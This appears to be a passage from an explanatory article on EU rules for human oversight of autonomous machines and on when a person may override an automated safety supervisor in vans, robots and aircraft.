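The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

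From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as mobile robots and driverless construction or farm machines, to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This function is a remote link for a person, whom the regulation calls the supervisor, and is not itself a safety supervisor. The link must accurately show that person what the machine is doing and alert them when a dangerous situation needs attention. The person may use it only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

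A machine supervisor therefore cannot satisfy either duty by itself, because both texts require a person. But it can make human oversight more realistic by stopping the machine safely and alerting a person, and Article 14 does not require someone to watch every second. A person with a stop button, in turn, cannot replace a supervisor for dangers that arise within a second. A company that removed automatic braking because a human overseer was present might be able to show that it had oversight, but it would repeat Uber's mistake of relying on a person to brake in time.

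Aslam and colleagues report that Germany's rules on autonomous driving similarly require a system that lets remote operators monitor and control road vehicles.

### May a human override the supervisor?

There are good arguments for letting people override the supervisor. It can act on wrong inputs or badly chosen rules, and a person may see at once that an intervention is a mistake. In the 737 MAX accidents, an automated system kept repeating a wrong command while the pilots tried to counteract it. Auto GCAS always lets the pilot intervene. A car that stays stopped can also endanger others, for example by blocking an ambulance. During the San Francisco power cut, firefighters had to move a stopped car to make room for more fire engines.

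There are also arguments against letting people override the supervisor. People often override safeguards because they are in a hurry, annoyed by false alarms or unaware of a danger that the supervisor has detected. A remote operator may also have less information than the machine. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, a van moving at 10 km/h travels 5 metres before it begins to brake. Someone who steps out 3 metres ahead would have only the supervisor to protect them. An override that disables the supervisor removes this protection in an unusual situation, when it is most needed.

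Much of the disagreement disappears if the rule treats overrides that slow or stop the vehicle differently from those that keep it moving. Anyone responsible for a ground vehicle should be able to slow it down, or stop it where stopping is safe. Permission to override the supervisor and keep driving should be much more limited. The dependability cage's limited mode is a good model, because the operator can only choose from modes that engineers have prepared, and the van still checks a smaller zone as it passes the obstacle. But the operator can also switch the cage off completely from the control panel. This is useful for recovering a van with a faulty sensor, although it would be safer to reserve the option for someone at the vehicle who can see the space around it, and to cap the speed at walking pace.

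Similarly, the Machinery Regulation lets the person start or move a machine remotely only if they can see its working area, directly or through cameras, and if its protective devices are working.

An aircraft with a pilot on board needs a different rule, because it cannot safely stop in flight and a wrong intervention can be fatal within seconds. A trained pilot who can see and feel what the aircraft is doing should have the final say while conscious. The case for giving a remote pilot the final say is weaker when the picture is delayed and the link is unreliable, and the supervisor must be able to act alone if the link fails.
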